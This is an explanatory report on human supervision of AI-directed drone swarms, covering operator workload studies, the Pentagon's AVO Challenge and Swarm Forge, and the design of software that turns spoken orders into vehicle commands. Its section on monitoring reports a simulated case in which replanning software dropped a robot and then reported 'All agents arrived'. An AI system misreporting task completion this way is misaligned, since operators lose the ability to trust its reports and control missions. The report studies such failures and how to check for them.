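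Interruptions explain more of the commanders' workload. Both commanders said it rose when they had to pick out individual vehicles, and they were comfortable when they could leave that choice to the software. In one early shift, the software assigned real and simulated drones to the same jobs, and a commander had to select only the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

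The 3% figure also has a serious gap because the researchers could not measure visual workload. The virtual reality headset left no room for an eye tracker, so they used an average from a model of a person supervising one aircraft. The estimates therefore cannot capture moments when the commander had too much to look at, which matters because the job is largely visual. Stress seems to have caused errors in the opposite direction by raising the estimates of physical effort. Adams and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

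### Typed and spoken orders

The Pentagon wants operators to give orders in plain language. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test such interfaces and suggest that much of the remaining work is checking the software's planned actions.

In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), a language model turned an operator's requests into plans for search drones. Missions succeeded 94% of the time with the operator involved and 62% without. Workload rose from 28.3 to 42.8 out of 100 on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that covers mental demand, effort and frustration, among other burdens. The paper calls this increase minimal, although the score rose by about half. Two other set-ups in the comparison scored about 70, and the higher success rate made the operator worth involving despite the added workload.

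*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) combines a language model with formal rules about the order in which things must happen. Eighteen volunteers completed three increasingly difficult scenarios, using four kinds of on-screen controls to guide the planning. Their physiological responses stayed comparatively stable when a task could start immediately with little involvement from them. This fits the invented example, in which checking used up the time saved by speech.

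Two other studies are less informative about workload. With *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a person types one sentence, such as a request to check some houses for fire, and the software plans a mission for one to five drones. The experiments produced a rule relating mission time to the number of drones, which helps the operator decide how many to send. In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), groups of four cleaned a virtual apartment together by talking. People played the robots, so the study leaves out the errors in understanding speech that make checking necessary.

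*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) addresses those errors. Software can mishear an order, or hear it correctly and misjudge which drone or place the speaker meant, so the paper argues that the software must validate the meaning before any drone moves. Whether software or the operator does this matters a great deal for fan-out, because the operator keeps most of the time that speech saves if software can do it reliably.

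The software can also speak to the operator. Earlier research reviewed in the same paper found that spoken alerts reduce the demand on the operator's eyes and speed up reactions, but their usefulness depends on how busy the operator already is.

### Losing track of the fleet

Psychologists call an operator's grasp of what is going on *situation awareness*. It has three levels: noticing what is there, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

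*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested the first level. Its 34 participants watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate the workload from 1 to 7. Accuracy fell when the number of drones rose by eight from one clip to the next, and improved when it dropped by eight.

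Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy but did affect workload. People tended to find a given number of drones at least as tiring as usual when the swarm had just shrunk by two, and no more tiring than usual when it had just grown by two. An operator who loses a couple of drones may therefore get no immediate relief. Hunt and colleagues note that software could often detect a missing drone automatically. Their participants watched very short clips and gave no orders, so the experiment measures how well people keep track of a swarm, not how well they command one. In *From One to Many* (2024), people found a task harder as the number of active robots rose, particularly in longer sessions.

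Automation can make the problem worse by giving the operator less to do. People who are no longer engaged in a task are slow to notice when it goes wrong, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) tests a remedy in which people can either set a goal for the whole group or take over a single robot. Fourteen pairs of people used this approach to direct eight robots in a building task. Earlier work by the same researchers found that it improved the performance of a single operator. The approach may not work for a hundred vehicles, since controlling vehicles individually wore out the OFFSET commanders.

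Better displays can help people divide their attention among robots without reducing their overall workload. With *HORUS* (2025), a mixed-reality interface for robot teams, people tended to send robots to separate areas, while people using ordinary remote control often dealt with one robot at a time. Overall workload was almost identical, at 2.43 and 2.48 on a five-point scale. Frustration was lower with HORUS, but mental demand was higher.

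A third approach puts a robot between the person and the swarm. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people steered a swarm with the help of a robot that herded it like a sheepdog. Workload averaged 9.66 on a 21-point scale, compared with 11.87 under direct remote control. The participants still had to watch the swarm's shape and time their commands.

### Over-reliance on the software

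An operator who looks in the right place may still reach the wrong conclusion. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, for example by approving a plan that sends a boat into the shallows. In an error of omission, a person misses something the software did not flag, such as a stretch of coast that no drone has searched.

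Advice from the software can also distract the operator. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, one version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked aircraft that needed their attention. In the busy session, their aircraft spent as long in queues as those of people who had only the plain table.

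The evidence is less clear on how strongly automation bias would affect trained drone operators. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct mistakes when a correction took extra effort. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and it found that the bias was weak or absent when experts did realistic work. Many of the people in the other studies were online workers with little reason to care about the answer. Drone operators have strong reasons to care, but they may have very little time. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), some studies found that time pressure increases reliance on automation, and others found that it reduces that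 reliance.

One remedy that works in other fields is to make people decide before they see the software's recommendation. This suits a doctor reading one scan better than an operator directing 50 drones, who would have to plan every route herself and would save no time. Making the software's output easy to check looks more promising. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can increase it otherwise. For the coastal search, the software might draw the boat's route on a map with the shallows marked, so the operator can quickly see the mistake.

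### Stress, jamming and new users

None of these experiments put the operator under fire. Combat would add fear and lack of sleep, and mistakes could kill people. The closest the experiments came to that pressure was one day in November 2021, when distinguished visitors watched Raytheon's swarm and the commander rated stress at 7 out of 7 shortly before the start. Adams and colleagues classified 16% of their workload estimates as overload while most of the visitors were there, and under 5% afterwards. The team was also launching as many vehicles as it could for the audience, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from stress.

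The experiments did not test deliberate jamming either, but OFFSET's network faults give some idea of its effects. At one point the vehicles' position reports were at least half a minute late, but the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," one commander said. The fan-out formula is little use in such conditions, because a drone that cannot report a problem has to wait until the operator notices its silence. Even with working links and only four aircraft, problems the operator had not noticed caused the longest waits.

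Training varied widely between studies. Both OFFSET commanders had helped to build their system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Cummings and Mitchell gave their participants 90 to 120 minutes of training and required them to pass a practice session. Hunt and colleagues' participants had a five-minute video and a short tutorial, but their task was only to watch. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), performance improved over repeated attempts, so people can learn such interfaces. None of these studies measured how long an ordinary soldier would need to train before taking charge of a hundred vehicles.

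## The $100 million contest opened in January 2026

The AVO Challenge is a contest to build software that, unlike OFFSET's, does not need experts to run it. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* describes the goal as letting an ordinary service member with no special training direct a group of unmanned vehicles by voice or text. DIU, DAWG and the Navy gave companies from 13 to 25 January 2026 to apply.

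### Rules and deadlines

The $100 million is the maximum for all the awards combined. DIU expected to make several awards, but its announcement does not divide the money among winners or sprints, so a company could not tell from it how much a winner would receive.

Companies could enter only before the first sprint, and each had to complete one sprint to reach the next. DIU's detailed guidance for applicants, which Breaking Defense quotes, gave selected companies 10 days after being notified to begin the first round of testing, with harder stages to follow over the next six months. A company that learned of the contest on opening day therefore had 22 days, plus however long DIU took to choose, to prepare for the first test. That is very little time to write such software from scratch, so DIU evidently wanted companies that already had most of it, which fits the phrase "market-ready" in its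 announcement.

The rules also meant that the field could only shrink. A start-up whose software began to work in March, for example, could not replace a company that dropped out in April. Manson reported for Bloomberg, in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*, that the contest had five phases and only a handful of entrants. If five companies started and each had an 80% chance of passing each phase, each would have a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of finishing. On average between one and two companies would finish, and there would be a 14% chance that none did. The pass rate is invented, and real failures would probably cluster, since a hard phase is hard for everyone.

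### Prizes and the contracts behind them

In ordinary defence procurement, officials specify in detail what they want, companies submit proposals, and the winner is paid to build it. A prize contest gives companies more say in what to build. MITRE's *Challenge-Based Acquisition* (2021), a guide for government buyers, recommends stating the need and how proposed solutions will be evaluated, then letting companies decide how to meet the need. Companies usually bring a simplified version of their product, and evaluators test how well it does the job.

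This approach corrects a weakness of Replicator, whose software contractors talked of coordinating thousands of vehicles when they had only just won the work. In a contest, companies have to demonstrate their software first, so the results depend on what the tests reward. If a sprint rewards quick responses to clear speech in a quiet room, the software that advances will be good at that but may be no better than its rivals at coping with a lost boat.

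The prize format suits companies that are new to defence. GAO (2025), the auditing agency of the US Congress, reports that such companies named the complexity and cost of the government's special contract terms among the barriers to working with it. A prize lets them show their software before they take on all of those terms. But the short deadlines suit companies with money and engineers to spare, and a university laboratory with a good idea would have struggled to be ready.

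The follow-on contracts may be worth more than the prizes. Emil Michael, then DIU's acting director and the under secretary for research and engineering, said companies that could perform would "move immediately into follow-on contracts". The Pentagon had promised less to entrants in Project G.I., an earlier prize contest. NSIN, a Pentagon innovation network, told them that winning made a product eligible for a follow-on prototype agreement but guaranteed nothing.

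Project G.I. used a law that also closely fits the AVO Challenge, although DIU's announcement of the challenge does not mention that law. The law, *Prizes for advanced technology achievements* in the U.S. Code, allows the Pentagon to reward promising research and prototypes with procurement contracts as well as cash. The current text lists DIU's director among the officials who may run such contests, but an older copy does not.

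Prototype agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook. According to the Defense Acquisition University, they can also lead quickly to a production contract without a new competition. If AVO's follow-on contracts take this form, the company that remains after the last sprint could supply the software for years without competing again. Outsiders might find it hard to follow what happened next, since GAO notes that poor data had limited what the department itself knew about its use of such agreements.

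In May 2026, DIU and the Army opened another contest, worth $30 million, to adapt driverless-car technology for military vehicles (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and the Army Launch Driverless Cars Prize Challenge*, 2026).

### Three sample orders

The orchestrator has to take orders by voice, text or touch. DIU calls touch input "haptic", which Strachan, in *Team Players*, takes to mean a graphical interface, such as a map the operator can tap or draw on. Breaking Defense expected voice to be the hardest of the three, because speech systems still lagged behind text in January 2026. But people talk faster than they type, and troops in danger want their hands and eyes free.

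The sample orders in the guidance vary widely in difficulty. One is "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which means a diagonal line with each vehicle behind and to the left of the one in front. The software has to work out five positions and five routes, but the order leaves little to interpret. It also falls short of what Donovan asked for, because the operator still chooses the vehicles and their formation.

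Another order is for the vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for instructions "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software has to track that condition, perhaps for hours, and needs the line's location and a definition of a threat. The order also omits what the vehicles should do if a threat crosses. A person would fall back on the briefing or ask, but software needs a standing rule or a working link for requesting instructions.

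Strachan cites a third example from DIU: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure". The software can identify "that vessel" only if it has data on what the operator is looking at or pointing to, which is a good reason to combine speech with a touchscreen. The order also sets two limits without ranking them. If a rescue worker tells a drone to stay 200 metres from the cliffs and keep the whole beach in view, it may be unable to do both, and the software has to detect this and alert her.

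### Requirements for the software

Besides working with the military's existing vehicles, the software has to combine data from the whole fleet in real time and stay within limits set by the operator, according to NextGen Defense. These requirements are harder to meet when a company has no say in how the vehicles are designed. If a boat reports its position only once a minute, software on the operator's console can't make it report more often.

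AI Spectrum India, a minor news site, reports that DIU also asked for a universal command format, so that an order has the same form whichever machine carries it out. The site says DIU wanted "platform playbooks" from which the software selects suitable actions for each vehicle, and logs for oversight and review.

A log is most useful if it records every step between the operator's words and the vehicle's movements. Suppose a rescue boat runs aground in the shallows. The operator may have given the wrong order, the software may have interpreted "south" as "north", or the boat may have failed to follow a correct command. Each fault has a different remedy, and investigators cannot tell the first two apart if the log contains only the final command.

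Under DIU's guidance, the orchestrator "must" function when radio connections come and go, but it "may also eventually" have to run on local computers with no access to remote data centres. NextGen Defense reports both as firm requirements. The looser wording on local computers matters to competitors because the largest AI models run in data centres. A company could do well in an early sprint with a model too big for any unit to take into the field.

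DIU also required the display to show realistically which links are working and what the vehicles are doing on their own, to prevent "false assumptions of control". For example, a search drone that flies at 15 metres per second and last reported its position 30 seconds ago could be 450 metres from its symbol on the map. If the symbol looks normal, the operator has no reason to doubt it. An accurate display would mark the position as old and show whether the drone will continue, wait or fly home while out of contact.

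This requirement is among the best in the published set because it addresses the unnoticed problems that caused the longest waits in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. It is also hard to satisfy with software alone, since the display can only be as accurate as the vehicles' reports.

The published requirements do not specify a minimum number of vehicles, a limit on training time or an acceptable rate of misunderstood orders. DIU could hardly score the sprints without such figures, so it may have given them to the entrants privately.

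### Five phases, and the question of weapons

The first phase covers only software, with real vehicles to follow. This order is sensible because a misunderstood command does no damage in a simulation, whereas a captain ended up in the water during the Navy's tests off California. The later phases are more contentious. According to a Pentagon description quoted by Manson, they include "target-related awareness and sharing" and, ultimately, "launch to termination".

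The first phrase most naturally means that vehicles detect possible targets and share the information with one another and the operator. A coastal search needs the same ability, with the missing kayaker as the target. The second phrase is less clear. "Termination" could mean the end of a mission, when the vehicles land or run out of power. It could also mean "flight termination", the engineering term for deliberately ending a flight for safety. It could equally mean the moment when a drone hits something and destroys itself, since the program involves consumable drones.

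Manson reads the contest as aimed at offensive use, citing Dodd's remark that the software would directly affect the vehicles' "lethality". That seems right, because Dodd was describing the purpose of the whole contest and would have had little reason to mention lethality if the Pentagon wanted the software only for unarmed reconnaissance. Together with the phrase about targets, his remark is good evidence that the organisers intend the orchestrator to direct armed vehicles too.

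Neither phrase specifies how much the software may decide. An operator could identify each target and approve each attack, with the orchestrator only passing on the order. The operator could also approve an attack in general terms and let the software choose the vehicle and the moment, or set a goal and let the software find the targets. "Launch to termination" could describe any of these arrangements, or a test with unarmed vehicles.

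Some defence officials told Manson that generative AI, the kind that produces text and other content, should only translate orders, not control how drones behave. They worried about a system that turned speech into operational decisions with no human involved. The distinction is useful, but DIU's sample orders show how hard it is to apply. Software needs a definition of "threat" to translate "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo" into commands. If no person has defined it beforehand and the language model supplies the definition, the model is making a decision as well as translating.

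### The AI strategy of the same week

DIU opened the contest one day after the Pentagon published a new AI strategy, a memo Hegseth had signed on 9 January. The memo sets out seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months (Department of War, 2026). Three are for fighting, two for intelligence and two for everyday work. The memo does not name AVO, but it refers to further initiatives in classified annexes, which could include AVO.

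The contest nevertheless follows the strategy closely. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He also prefers competition between small teams to central planning, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. Michael, who ran DIU when the contest opened, was one of two officials due to receive the projects' monthly reports. He promised to "match the velocity of America's AI industry" in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*.

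A contest planned for six months may reveal failures quickly, but it leaves little time to find out why they happened, a drawback the memo does not discuss. OFFSET ran for four years, and Brown and Adams published their analysis of its traffic jams more than a year after the last experiment.

One of the memo's orders could help AVO considerably. Hegseth told managers who buy AI systems to insist on modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to connect its own products without the main contractor's help. An orchestrator meant to work with any maker's vehicles depends on such interfaces. Without this requirement, a manufacturer that prefers to sell its own control software has an incentive to make competing software hard to connect.

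The memo also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, or by 8 July. The department wanted models free of usage rules that might limit lawful military applications. The AI companies in the contest had their own usage rules, and some would soon have to decide how much to relax them.

### Swarm Forge

The first of the seven projects, Swarm Forge, pairs elite military units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI. On 8 January, the day before Hegseth signed the memo, it held a demonstration at Camp Blanding, Florida. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026), troops launched four first-person-view drones towards a column of inflatable tanks. One drone led the other three, which struck at almost the same time. Officials called it the first "kinetic" drone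 swarm on American soil, meaning the first to use live explosives.

Accounts of who chose the targets differ. The narrator of the Pentagon's video says that the leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a single human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. Auterion (2026) says in its release that the operator assigned objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation, collision avoidance and the final approach.

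Both accounts could be true if the operator marked the tanks and the leader drone then recognised them with its camera. But recognising a target that someone has marked is very different from choosing one, and a video of less than a minute and a half can't show which the drone did. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how the drones had used AI, a defence official did not specify.

Three hits on inflatable tanks at a training site, with nobody shooting back, cannot prove Auterion's claim that the test showed swarm tactics to be "operational, not theoretical". The group was also far smaller than OFFSET's swarms, though the live explosives were new. The official also said the operator had commanded three types of drone through a common communication system, a modest step towards a mixed fleet. Nathan Ecelbarger, whose drone association helped run the event, told DefenseScoop that senior commanders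 might one day face swarms of hundreds, and that only more live tests could show how to manage them.

Swarm Forge became a separate competition in the spring. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office asked companies for proposals by 17 April and planned a test called Crucible for 22 to 26 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026). Each entrant had to fly at least four aircraft at once, a low requirement but more than DIU had published for AVO. The office wanted aircraft and control software from several companies, and said that different models from one manufacturer would not count as a mixed group.

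The Swarm Forge contest is for complete packages of small aircraft, software and tactics, ready to hand to military units within 90 days. AVO is for software alone, but covers boats and ground vehicles as well as aircraft. Swarm Forge's organisers asked for decentralised control, so that a group can carry on after losing a member, with "minimal operator intervention" but under "meaningful human command". Donovan wanted AVO's operator always to understand what the system was doing and why, which is harder when the drones make decisions among themselves. A unit could in principle use both, with an orchestrator giving orders to a Swarm Forge group, but the operator would then depend on the group's reports to know what it had decided.

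## How software turns a spoken order into tasks for many vehicles

Suppose a rescue worker with two drones and an unmanned boat says, "Search this coastline and avoid the harbour." None of the vehicles can carry out that order directly. A drone's autopilot accepts commands such as "fly to this latitude and longitude at 40 metres", and the boat accepts a different set. An orchestrator translates the order into these commands in about seven steps.

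| Step | Result for the coastal order | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | The sentence as text | A speech model |
| Interpretation | A form stating what to search and where not to go | A large language model |
| Checking | The form accepted or sent back | Conventional code |
| Task allocation | One area of coast for each vehicle | Conventional code |
| Translation | Commands in each vehicle's own format | Conventional code |
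| Readback | A summary for the operator to approve | Code for the facts, a language model for the wording |
| Monitoring and replanning | Alerts and new tasks | Code to detect problems, a language model to help explain them |

The last column follows from how the two kinds of software fail. A language model handles phrasing that nobody foresaw, but it may interpret the same order differently at different times, and engineers cannot test every sentence a person might say. Conventional code handles only the inputs its programmers planned for, but it gives the same result every time, so engineers can test it on awkward cases, such as a route that passes one metre inside the harbour boundary.

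Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026) draw a similar division in *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, based on their experience of sea trials at NATO's maritime research centre. They rule out current language models for steering, estimating position and managing communications. They expect the most benefit in diagnosing faults, because crews at sea spend much of their time working out which part failed first. Their paper is an argument and includes no experiment.

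### From speech to a structured command

Speech recognition adds a delay. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) compared two speech models that translated commands from several European languages into English, which took about 4.0 and 5.2 seconds per command. The operator can look at something else while she waits, but then has to check the result.

Noise is a more serious problem. If wind drowns out "avoid", the software may receive "search this coastline and the harbour", a sensible order that sends vehicles to the place they were meant to avoid. A speech model can give each word a confidence score, and the software can ask for a repeat when a score is low. But the scores may be high even when the model has misheard the order, especially if the misheard sentence makes sense.

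Next, a language model turns the text into a structured command, which is a form with fixed fields:

- **Action:** search
- **Area:** the stretch of coast marked on the operator's map
- **Keep out of:** the harbour
- **Vehicles:** any available
- **Deadline:** none given
- **If the link fails:** follow the standing rule

Even this short order is ambiguous. "This coastline", like "that vessel" in DIU's sample order, depends on what the operator has marked or pointed to. "The harbour" could mean only the water inside the breakwater, or it could include the approach channel and the air above. The software could ask the operator to clarify, but each question takes some of the operator's time and needs a working link, and the software can only ask about an ambiguity it has detected.

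A language model may also fill a blank field with something plausible, such as a deadline nobody gave or the wrong coordinates for the harbour. One safeguard is to let the model choose only from named places on the map, while ordinary code looks up the coordinates. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Khatana, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports supporting evidence from a driving simulator. The language model sometimes produced waypoints that were invalid or off the map when given the road network as raw coordinates, but it consistently produced valid routes when given a list of which points connected to which. Even with this safeguard, the model can still pick the wrong harbour if the map has two.

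Some systems go further and translate the order into formal logic. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a real drone that received an order much like the rescue worker's, to search three areas within 60 seconds while avoiding all no-fly zones. In the logic, "avoid" becomes a condition that must hold throughout the 60 seconds, and "search" becomes one that must be met at some point during them. A route that crosses a no-fly zone for even two seconds fails the first condition.

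### Permitted actions and boundaries

Conventional code now compares the command with a list of permitted actions. In CommandSwarm, the language model writes a plan and a fixed program rejects it if the format is wrong or if any action is not on the list. Majeed and Majid trained a fairly small model on 2,063 artificial examples and tested it on 50 orders. Training raised the share of plans the program accepted from 0% to 72% when the prompt contained no worked examples, and from 94% to 98% when it contained two.

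Majeed and Majid acknowledge that acceptance is a low bar. A plan to search the harbour and avoid the coastline would pass because both actions are permitted.

Other checks need geometry and arithmetic. The software has to test whole routes as well as destinations, since the harbour may lie between the launch point and the area to be searched. It also has to check endurance, because a drone that needs 6 minutes to reach its area, 12 to search it and 6 to return cannot do the job on a 20-minute battery. *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) adds other grounds for rejection, such as steps in the wrong order or two robots that need the same resource. In its design, the language model can only propose, and nothing becomes part of the mission until it has passed checks against fixed rules.

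Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, call the language model an "untrusted commander". Their program, DroneServer, sits between the model and the drone. It validates every command, requires confirmation for some and enforces a separate geofence (a virtual boundary). In 110 trials of geofence violations, no aircraft left the permitted zone. This is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7%. A geofence also cannot protect a harbour if someone has mapped it in the wrong place.

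### Dividing the coast between the vehicles

Suppose that the coast outside the harbour has three areas, and that each vehicle will search one. A and B are the drones and C is the boat. Their travel times in minutes are:

| Vehicle | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 10 |

A simple method is to repeatedly assign the shortest remaining trip. A goes to area 1 (4 minutes), C goes to area 2 (9) and B is left with area 3 (12), for a total of 25 minutes. The best assignment sends A to area 2 (6), B to area 1 (5) and C to area 3 (10), for a total of 21.

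The simple method goes wrong with its first choice. A is the closest vehicle to area 1, but going to area 2 instead adds only 2 minutes to its trip, while it would add 5 to B's, so sending B to area 1 takes less total time.

Three vehicles can be assigned to three areas in only six ways, so a program can try them all, but ten vehicles and ten areas allow 3,628,800 assignments. A standard procedure called the Hungarian method finds the best assignment without trying each one. Subtracting the same number from every entry in a row or column lowers the total time of every possible assignment by the same amount, so the best one stays the best. In this table, the method can subtract a total of 17 minutes from the rows, 3 from the columns and 1 more in a final adjustment. The best assignment then consists entirely of zeros, so its original total is the 21 minutes removed.

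However, the assignment with the shortest total travel time may not be the best for the search. Under the 21-minute assignment, the last vehicle arrives after 10 minutes. Sending A to area 3, B to area 1 and C to area 2 takes 23 minutes in total, but the last vehicle arrives after 9. Getting a vehicle to every area sooner probably matters more to a missing kayaker than saving two minutes of total travel. The order "search this coastline" doesn't specify which to prioritize, so a person has to decide.

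Language models can still help to prepare the table. In *FLEET* (2025), a language model works out which tasks depend on others and scores how well each robot suits each task. A conventional optimiser then makes the schedule, or a quick auction does if time is short. This division is sensible because the scoring requires general knowledge, such as whether a boat suits a rocky shore, and finding the smallest total is only arithmetic.

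### Allocation when links fail

So far, one program on the rescue worker's console has done the planning. It can compare all the options, but only while every vehicle can report to it.

The vehicles could instead allocate tasks among themselves, as in a swarm, but they would need consistent information. Suppose each vehicle has a copy of the table and calculates the best plan on its own. A then meets a headwind that raises its time to area 2 from 6 minutes to 9, and its message about this gets lost. In A's updated table, the best plan is now the 23-minute one, so A heads for area 3. B and C still have the old table, so B goes to area 1 and C also goes to area 3. Every vehicle has calculated correctly, but two are searching area 3 and none is searching area 2.

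In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) simulated four robots and ten targets to compare five methods for dividing up the targets before the robots set off. When half the messages were lost, two methods still produced a complete and stable plan in all 100 trials. The other three did so in 9, 4 and 3 trials.

One of the two successful methods, a distributed version of the Hungarian method, needed no allocation messages in this test because all the robots started with the same data and each could calculate the same plan alone. This strongly supports giving every vehicle the full data before launch, but it does not show that the method can handle new information during a search. In a separate test with moving robots and poor links, robots using the same method made an average of 1.7 unnecessary visits per mission to targets that a robot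 had already reached.

Even the moving test was easier than real jamming would be, because Lott and Honary let the robots' collision warnings through while other messages were lost. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) notes another weakness of such research, which is that researchers commonly choose a method's settings under good communications and keep them when the network gets worse.

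DIU required the orchestrator to work with intermittent connections, so central planning alone would be a poor fit. A company could plan centrally while the links work and give each vehicle rules to follow when the links fail.

### Commands for each vehicle

The plan still has to reach each machine in a format it accepts. Many drones share a standard messaging language called MAVLink, which DroneServer uses to reach the two main families of open-source autopilot. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) presents an additional layer in which every drone or sensor has a machine-readable description of its functions. Software can then use a new machine without changes to the mission logic, if someone has written the description and the code behind it.

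A vehicle may be unable to follow a command even if the format is correct. *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (2026) explains why boats are difficult to plan for. Thrusters take a few seconds to respond, and wind and current push a boat off course. Most surface vessels also cannot move sideways, so a boat slightly off its line has to turn, go forward and turn again. A language model, in the paper's words, "only knows how people write about these effects". Vehicles following its unchecked plans hit a turbine tower or an underwater structure. They reached their goal when a program that predicts their motion corrected the plans first.

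Even so, that system called the language model only once per mission and did all later replanning without it.

### The readback

Before any vehicle moves, the orchestrator tells the operator that vehicle A will go to area 2, B to area 1 and C to area 3, and shows the harbour outlined in red. It should generate this description from the commands the vehicles are about to receive. If it uses the form the language model filled in instead, the operator may see a correct plan and approve commands that don't match it.

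*Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated case in which this would have mattered. An operator asked for a column, with the robots one behind another. The language model's plan had valid fields and passed the structural check, but its numbers described a line of robots side by side, and the robots formed that line. A sketch drawn from the numbers would have shown the mistake at once, unlike a sentence that repeated the word "column".

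Even a clear sketch takes time to check, and an operator who relies too much on the software may still miss the mistake.

### Monitoring and replanning

Once the vehicles are moving, software compares their reports with the plan and raises an alert if a vehicle is late, off course, silent or low on power. In *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025), a robot that detects something relevant notifies a central task manager, which makes a new plan. The task manager can pass part of a job to a person if no robot can do it.

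Replanning can hide a failure. In one run by Tuzov and colleagues, a component reported "All agents arrived" while one of the requested robots was still at its starting point. The software had dropped that robot during replanning and then checked only the others. Similarly, if the boat broke down, the software could drop area 3 and then correctly report that every area in the new plan had been searched. Tuzov and colleagues recommend keeping separate lists of the robots requested, planned, skipped and arrived. These lists would take almost no effort to add and would show the operator what was missing.

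It is also hard for software to judge from pictures whether a job is finished. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot programs written by AI, cites a test of 13 systems that judged the results of robot handling tasks. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. For a coastal search, it is safer to use each vehicle's position and camera angle to calculate which ground the cameras have covered.

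Long missions add the problem of keeping track of progress. Ramos Silva and Burke used a conventional script to run a 37.8-minute mission, and the drone continued when it lost contact with the script for 4 minutes. When language models supervised the same mission, six of nine trials failed. The models had to remember where the mission had started and which legs remained, while the software around them sent progress reports without having that information. The researchers conclude that the program keeping the mission record should also report the mission's status.

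### Success rates in recent experiments

Iannoli and colleagues tested six language models on 10 simulated drones, with no human help after the first order. Each model attempted each task ten times. The table shows the share of fully successful runs for four of the models.

| Model | Cover an area, with a planning tool | Form a star | Decide whether to irrigate a field |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
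| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 60% | 40% |

The two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 8B, never completed the irrigation task. All six models were at least about a year old by December 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better. Each score is based on ten attempts, so a single run changes it by 10 percentage points.

GPT-5.2 often got the drones to the right places in the first task but then failed to land them and switch off their motors. To make the star difficult, the software sent drones to distant positions so that their paths were likely to cross. GPT-5.2's drones collided three times in ten runs, and GLM 4.7's collided twice.

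The irrigation task is the clearest example of a decision that should not be left to a language model. The drones had to collect sensor readings and start irrigation if average humidity was at or below 57% or the temperature was at least 30°C. One line of conventional code would apply that rule correctly every time. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate too often and DeepSeek V3.2 too rarely.

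Models did better in other tests with easier tasks. In simulations by Ramos Silva and Burke, eight of eleven models completed between 90% and 100% of six flying missions. Models from five providers also flew real drones on a mission they had not seen before, and all ten attempts succeeded. The leading models' results differed on the missions with several steps.

There is less evidence on mixed fleets. *LLM-VLM Fusion Framework for Autonomous Maritime Port Inspection* (2026), which describes a system that plans inspections for drones and boats together, found that earlier maritime systems had not used a language model to plan for a mixed team. Khatana and colleagues compared one language model that planned for two vehicles with a separate model for each. The single planner was quicker on small tasks, but its advantage shrank as the number of places to visit grew. Because the comparison used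 only two vehicles, it does not show which design would suit a fleet of 50.

### What automatic checking adds

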